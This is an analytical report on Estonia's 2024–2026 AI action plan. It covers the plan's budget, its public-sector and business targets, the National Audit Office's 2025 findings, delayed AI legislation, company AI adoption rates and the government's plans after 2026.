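The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications wrote that Estonia would contribute at least €85 million to the AI plan over three years, or about €28 million a year, nearly three times the annual budget of the second kratt plan. The sum is money already available in the state budget, not an estimate of what the work will cost. The ministry gave the same figure in the draft it circulated for comment, so the consultation did not change it.

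The budgets listed for individual activities add up to a little over €90 million, counting annual sums for all three years and programmes that run past 2026 in full. About €42 million of this is for the public sector. A few entries give a funding need instead of a budget, and for others the cost is still to be worked out. The package of 15 billion Estonian words for training language models, one of the white paper's most specific promises, is among the entries without a stated budget.

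The National Audit Office of Estonia put the plan's budget at €60 million and did not explain the difference. By its count, only €12 million of this was for creating AI solutions, and the rest was for supporting work such as research, training and computing. It compared the total with €243 million planned for e-government development over the same period.

### What the six parts contain

The ministry wanted the public sector to have 300 AI solutions by the end of 2026, up from 130, and 85 organisations using AI, up from 60. It set aside €12 million to fund projects, €9.8 million for an AI competence centre and €9.7 million for at least 70 organisations to write AI plans and carry them out. Bürokratt received €5.8 million, partly to connect it to a general-purpose language model and to handle enquiries automatically with at least 90% accuracy. The number of organisations using it was to rise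 from eight to 100.

In its list of weaknesses, the ministry admitted that agencies often built what was easy, with little effect. It also warned that if Estonia left development to the large providers of language models, it could lose the skill to build its own, and the providers could control the service or its price.

**Private sector.** The plan's interim target is for 26% of companies to use AI by 2026. AIRE, a centre that helps manufacturers with AI and robotics, was to carry out 145 feasibility assessments of AI solutions and 38 demonstration projects, in which university researchers help a company test a solution before it invests. The science park Tehnopol was to support 15 pilot projects with grants of €15,000 to €50,000. Programmes of this size reach a few hundred companies at most, so the national share depends mainly on companies adopting AI without state help.

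**Research, education and skills.** The largest training item is €5.25 million for courses that 1,100 IT specialists should complete. Another €1 million pays for courses for 500 managers of small and medium-sized companies. The education ministry also had software ready to guide candidates through the spoken part of a language exam and transcribe their answers.

The Institute of the Estonian Language leads most of the language technology work. It had €626,000 to develop the state's translation portal, Tõlkevärav, which 20 institutions were to use by the end of 2026. The institute was also to increase the amount of good-quality Estonian text from 4 billion words to 15 billion, and to create a large language model specific to Estonian language and culture.

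**Trustworthy AI and law.** The ministries allotted €7.5 million to a centre of excellence for trustworthy AI, €2.6 million to technologies that protect privacy, and €2.8 million to making the data tracker compulsory. The tracker was to be connected to 30 information systems by the end of 2024 and to all important ones by the end of 2027. Most of the legal tasks have no budget.

**High-performance computing.** Estonia has a 1% share in LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, equivalent to about 194 graphics processors running continuously. By the end of 2023, Estonian users had used only about 40% of the country's allocation, so computing power was not yet the main constraint. The ministry expected full use in 2024–2027. Data protection rules also limit what users can process on LUMI, which matters most for agencies with personal data. The plan gives €600,000 a year to ETAIS, the consortium that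 runs scientific computing in Estonia and manages access to LUMI.

### A new ministry in charge

The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications led AI policy until December 2024, and the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs took over in January 2025. *Digiühiskonna programm 2025–2028* (Justiits- ja Digiministeerium, 2026), a draft programme under the Digital Agenda, lists the justice ministry as the lead, with RIA and the state's IT centre as partners.

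The move put one ministry in charge of both digital policy and drafting the laws it needed. Under the action plan, the justice ministry had been responsible for the rules on automated decisions and had shared the work on the EU AI Act with the economic affairs ministry. Having a single ministry in charge should have made coordination easier, but the legal work still fell behind schedule.

### The audit of May 2025

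The National Audit Office's overview, sent to parliament on 30 May 2025, is the most detailed outside review of the plan. The auditors analysed policy documents, surveyed 48 organisations and interviewed officials from 11. They finished in December 2024, so the findings cover only the first year of the action plan.

The auditors counted fewer than 30 AI solutions in active use and concluded that most solutions were still in testing and did not yet bring significant savings, better services or faster decisions. The 20 organisations that had built AI solutions were more positive, with 19 naming a lighter workload for staff as a benefit and nine naming cost savings. Because these are opinions, the white paper's planned measure of efficiency gains in euros would have helped to resolve the disagreement.

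Data quality was the most common obstacle, named by 16 of the 20. Thirteen named funding, 12 a lack of technical knowledge and 10 the law. Among all 48 organisations, 38 rated their data as poor or only satisfactory, which the survey defined as holding back many AI projects. A third of the organisations did nothing to assess or improve their data. These results support the white paper's decision to treat data and AI together, but also suggest that the decision had changed little in its first year.

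Data protection law restricts the use of personal data for training and running AI systems, but the auditors found that organisations also gave up on projects because they did not know the rules well enough. The auditors asked the justice ministry to provide more guidance, training and advice.

EU grants cover much of the cost of building AI systems in Estonia, but agencies usually have to pay for maintenance from their own budgets. Without that money the systems go out of date, which the auditors thought partly explained why so many of the 130 solutions were no longer in use. Planning could help, but 37 of the 48 organisations had no strategy or action plan for AI.

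The survey also found that 41 organisations used foreign ready-made AI tools and 35 used or had used ChatGPT, while Bürokratt had ten users. Thirty-three organisations had no internal rules for using such tools correctly and securely. The action plan's targets and the ministry's count of projects barely capture this kind of AI use, although a commercial chatbot was probably many officials' main experience of AI at work.

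Some infrastructure work was also late. Under the second kratt plan, a roadmap for shared AI infrastructure on the government cloud was due by September 2023. The new plan moved the deadline to 2024, and the state's IT centre was still at the analysis stage when the auditors asked.

### The transparency standard: from proposal to registry

The action plan assigned the white paper's transparency standard for algorithms to the economic affairs and justice ministries, with a deadline of the second quarter of 2024 and no budget. The ministries were to write the standard and its guidance, give agencies a simple tool for publishing details of their algorithms, and analyse whether the law should make publication compulsory. They saw the United Kingdom as a possible partner.

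The aim was for most of the public sector's algorithmic decision-support systems to meet the standard, with a target of 60 published algorithms by the end of 2026. That would be a fifth of the 300 AI solutions planned for the same date, but not all of those support decisions. Without a list of the ones that do, nobody can tell whether 60 is most of them.

Estonia told the ITU in 2025 that it had launched a public algorithm registry. A year later, the OECD's economic survey of Estonia still described an AI registry and mandatory transparency requirements as part of a governance framework "under development". These accounts could both be correct if the registry exists but agencies are not yet required to publish in it.

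### Laws behind schedule

By the end of 2024, the justice ministry was to send the government an amendment to the Administrative Procedure Act setting general rules for automated decisions. By the time of the audit, the deadline had moved to 2025. Agencies therefore began the second year of the plan without these rules, while the state was encouraging them to automate more.

Estonia's law implementing the EU AI Act will determine which authorities supervise AI systems and what penalties they can impose. The action plan's deadline for the law was the third quarter of 2025, and the auditors reported that a draft should be ready for approval in the second quarter. The OECD's description of the framework suggests that the work was still incomplete in 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an EU amendment has since postponed the duties for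 high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

The targets for the data tracker and the consent service also depended on new legislation. The ministry expected demand for the consent service to grow once the service had a legal basis, and wanted to extend it beyond finance. Every ministry was to prepare a plan for introducing the tracker by October 2024, but only if the legal basis existed by then. In May 2025, changes to the Public Information Act, which governs state databases, were not on the government's agenda. It is unclear which of these laws, if any, parliament had passed by late 2026.

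### AI in companies

Companies have come closer to their targets than the public sector has. According to the European Commission's *Digital Decade 2025 country reports* (2025), the share of companies using AI rose from 5.2% in 2023 to 13.9% in 2024, almost exactly Estonia's 14% milestone for the year. The close match is limited evidence of good planning, because Estonia submitted its revised targets in March 2025, when it may already have known the 2024 result.

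The share rose again to 23.4% in 2025, above the EU average of 20%, as Russo, Mollins and Rispal reported in the AI chapter of the OECD's 2026 survey. That was 2.6 percentage points below the action plan's target of 26% for 2026. The 75% target for 2030 is much harder to reach, because it requires the share to rise by over ten points a year for five years, slightly more than the 9.5 points gained in 2025. If the share only just reached 26% in 2026, it would then have to rise by more than 12 points a year.

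Growth in AI use may also slow once the companies that can adopt it most easily have done so. About 53% of large companies used AI in 2025, compared with a third of medium-sized companies and a fifth of small ones, and Estonia has many small companies. Russo and colleagues attribute much of the recent growth in many countries to ready-made tools that need little expertise or investment. Estonian companies use AI mostly for marketing and administration, and less than the EU average in production and research. The share of companies using AI could therefore keep rising without much effect on output.

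Estonia's productivity fell from about 89% of the EU average in 2021 to 79% in 2025, moving further from the government's goal of 110%. Russo and colleagues link the recent weakness to the economic downturn and high inflation, so the decline is not evidence that AI has failed to help, but wider use of AI has not been enough to offset it.

They recommend more demonstration projects in manufacturing, logistics and other traditional sectors, clear guidance on the AI Act, and more training for workers. AIRE began offering help with the Act in January 2026. AIRE's early results suggest that participating manufacturers have become more digitally mature, but a systematic evaluation is still needed.

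### Schools and the Estonian language

The biggest change in schools came from AI Leap, a programme that the action plan does not mention. The government launched it with private companies in September 2025. Its pilot gave 20,000 pupils in the last two years of secondary school access to AI tools and trained 4,700 teachers. The partners are training an Estonian version of ChatGPT Edu to guide pupils towards an answer instead of giving it. Researchers at the University of Tartu are following the long-term effects.

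In 2025, 62.5% of people aged 16 to 74 had at least basic digital skills, practically the same as in 2023. The white paper's 80% target is for data literacy, which is a different measure, but the lack of improvement in digital skills is a poor sign for that target.

In language technology, Estonia has mostly adapted models made elsewhere. Russo and colleagues found no large language model credited to Estonian developers. More than 1,300 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had been trained in Estonian, but only 99 were tailored to it. Estonia has also made a large amount of text available for Meta to train its models on. Russo and colleagues question whether a small economy needs its own models. Adaptation is cheaper and may give better results, but it leaves Estonia dependent on large providers, a risk the ministry warned about in the action plan.

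### Results against the 2026 targets

| Measure | End of 2023 | Target for end of 2026 | Latest figure | Source of latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using AI | 5.2% | 26% | 23.4% (2025) | Russo and colleagues |
| Public-sector AI solutions | 130 | 300 | More than 130 | Russo and colleagues |
| Public bodies that have used AI | 60 | 85 | About 60 | Russo and colleagues |
| Public bodies using Bürokratt | 8 | 100 | 10 | National Audit Office of Estonia |

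The public sector may have made progress that the two middle rows do not show, because the OECD survey takes its numbers from Estonian government sources of 2024 and 2025, which may repeat the old totals. But if the OECD had no better figures in 2026 than those from before the plan began, the government had not published any, although the ministry had promised to keep an up-to-date overview of results on its website.

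Bürokratt is the clearest shortfall. It gained two organisations in about a year and would have needed 90 more in the next two years to meet its target. The OECD survey describes it as a network of chatbots that can fill in forms, retrieve personal data with consent and start a benefit application. This is close to the original concept, but the description doesn't cover how many people can use these functions or how well they work. The ministry had noted in the action plan that generative AI had greatly raised agencies' expectations of Bürokratt, and many agencies could already compare it with ChatGPT.

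### Plans after 2026

The government changed some of its methods before the plan ended. In early 2026 it set up an AI Council of entrepreneurs and experts to advise the prime minister, focusing on a small number of high-impact projects. According to the OECD survey, the white paper also has a binding list of ten office processes to automate, including meeting notes, translations and paperwork for small purchases. Both steps resemble the Government Office's March 2024 advice to set priorities and begin with easy tasks. The list may mean that the ministry revised the white paper after the consultation.

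At the same time, the government was preparing a new development plan for the digital society, running to 2035. It sent the draft to parliament in February 2026. According to Reinaas (2026), in *"Eesti digiühiskonna arengukava 2035" eelnõu arutamisest Riigikogus*, the economic affairs committee discussed it on 16 March and again with interest groups on 9 April, and the full parliament debated it on 16 April. Reinaas, who chairs the committee, asked the government to take members' comments into account as it continued work on the plan.

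The new plan would presumably succeed the Digital Agenda 2030, which the white paper falls under. That would not automatically cancel the white paper, which runs to 2030, but the government would have to decide whether the white paper's goals still apply. The decision is more urgent for the AI action plan, which expires at the end of December 2026, and it is unclear whether another AI plan will follow. The ministry promised to analyse the results after the plan ends, so any new plan that starts in January 2027 will begin before that analysis exists.
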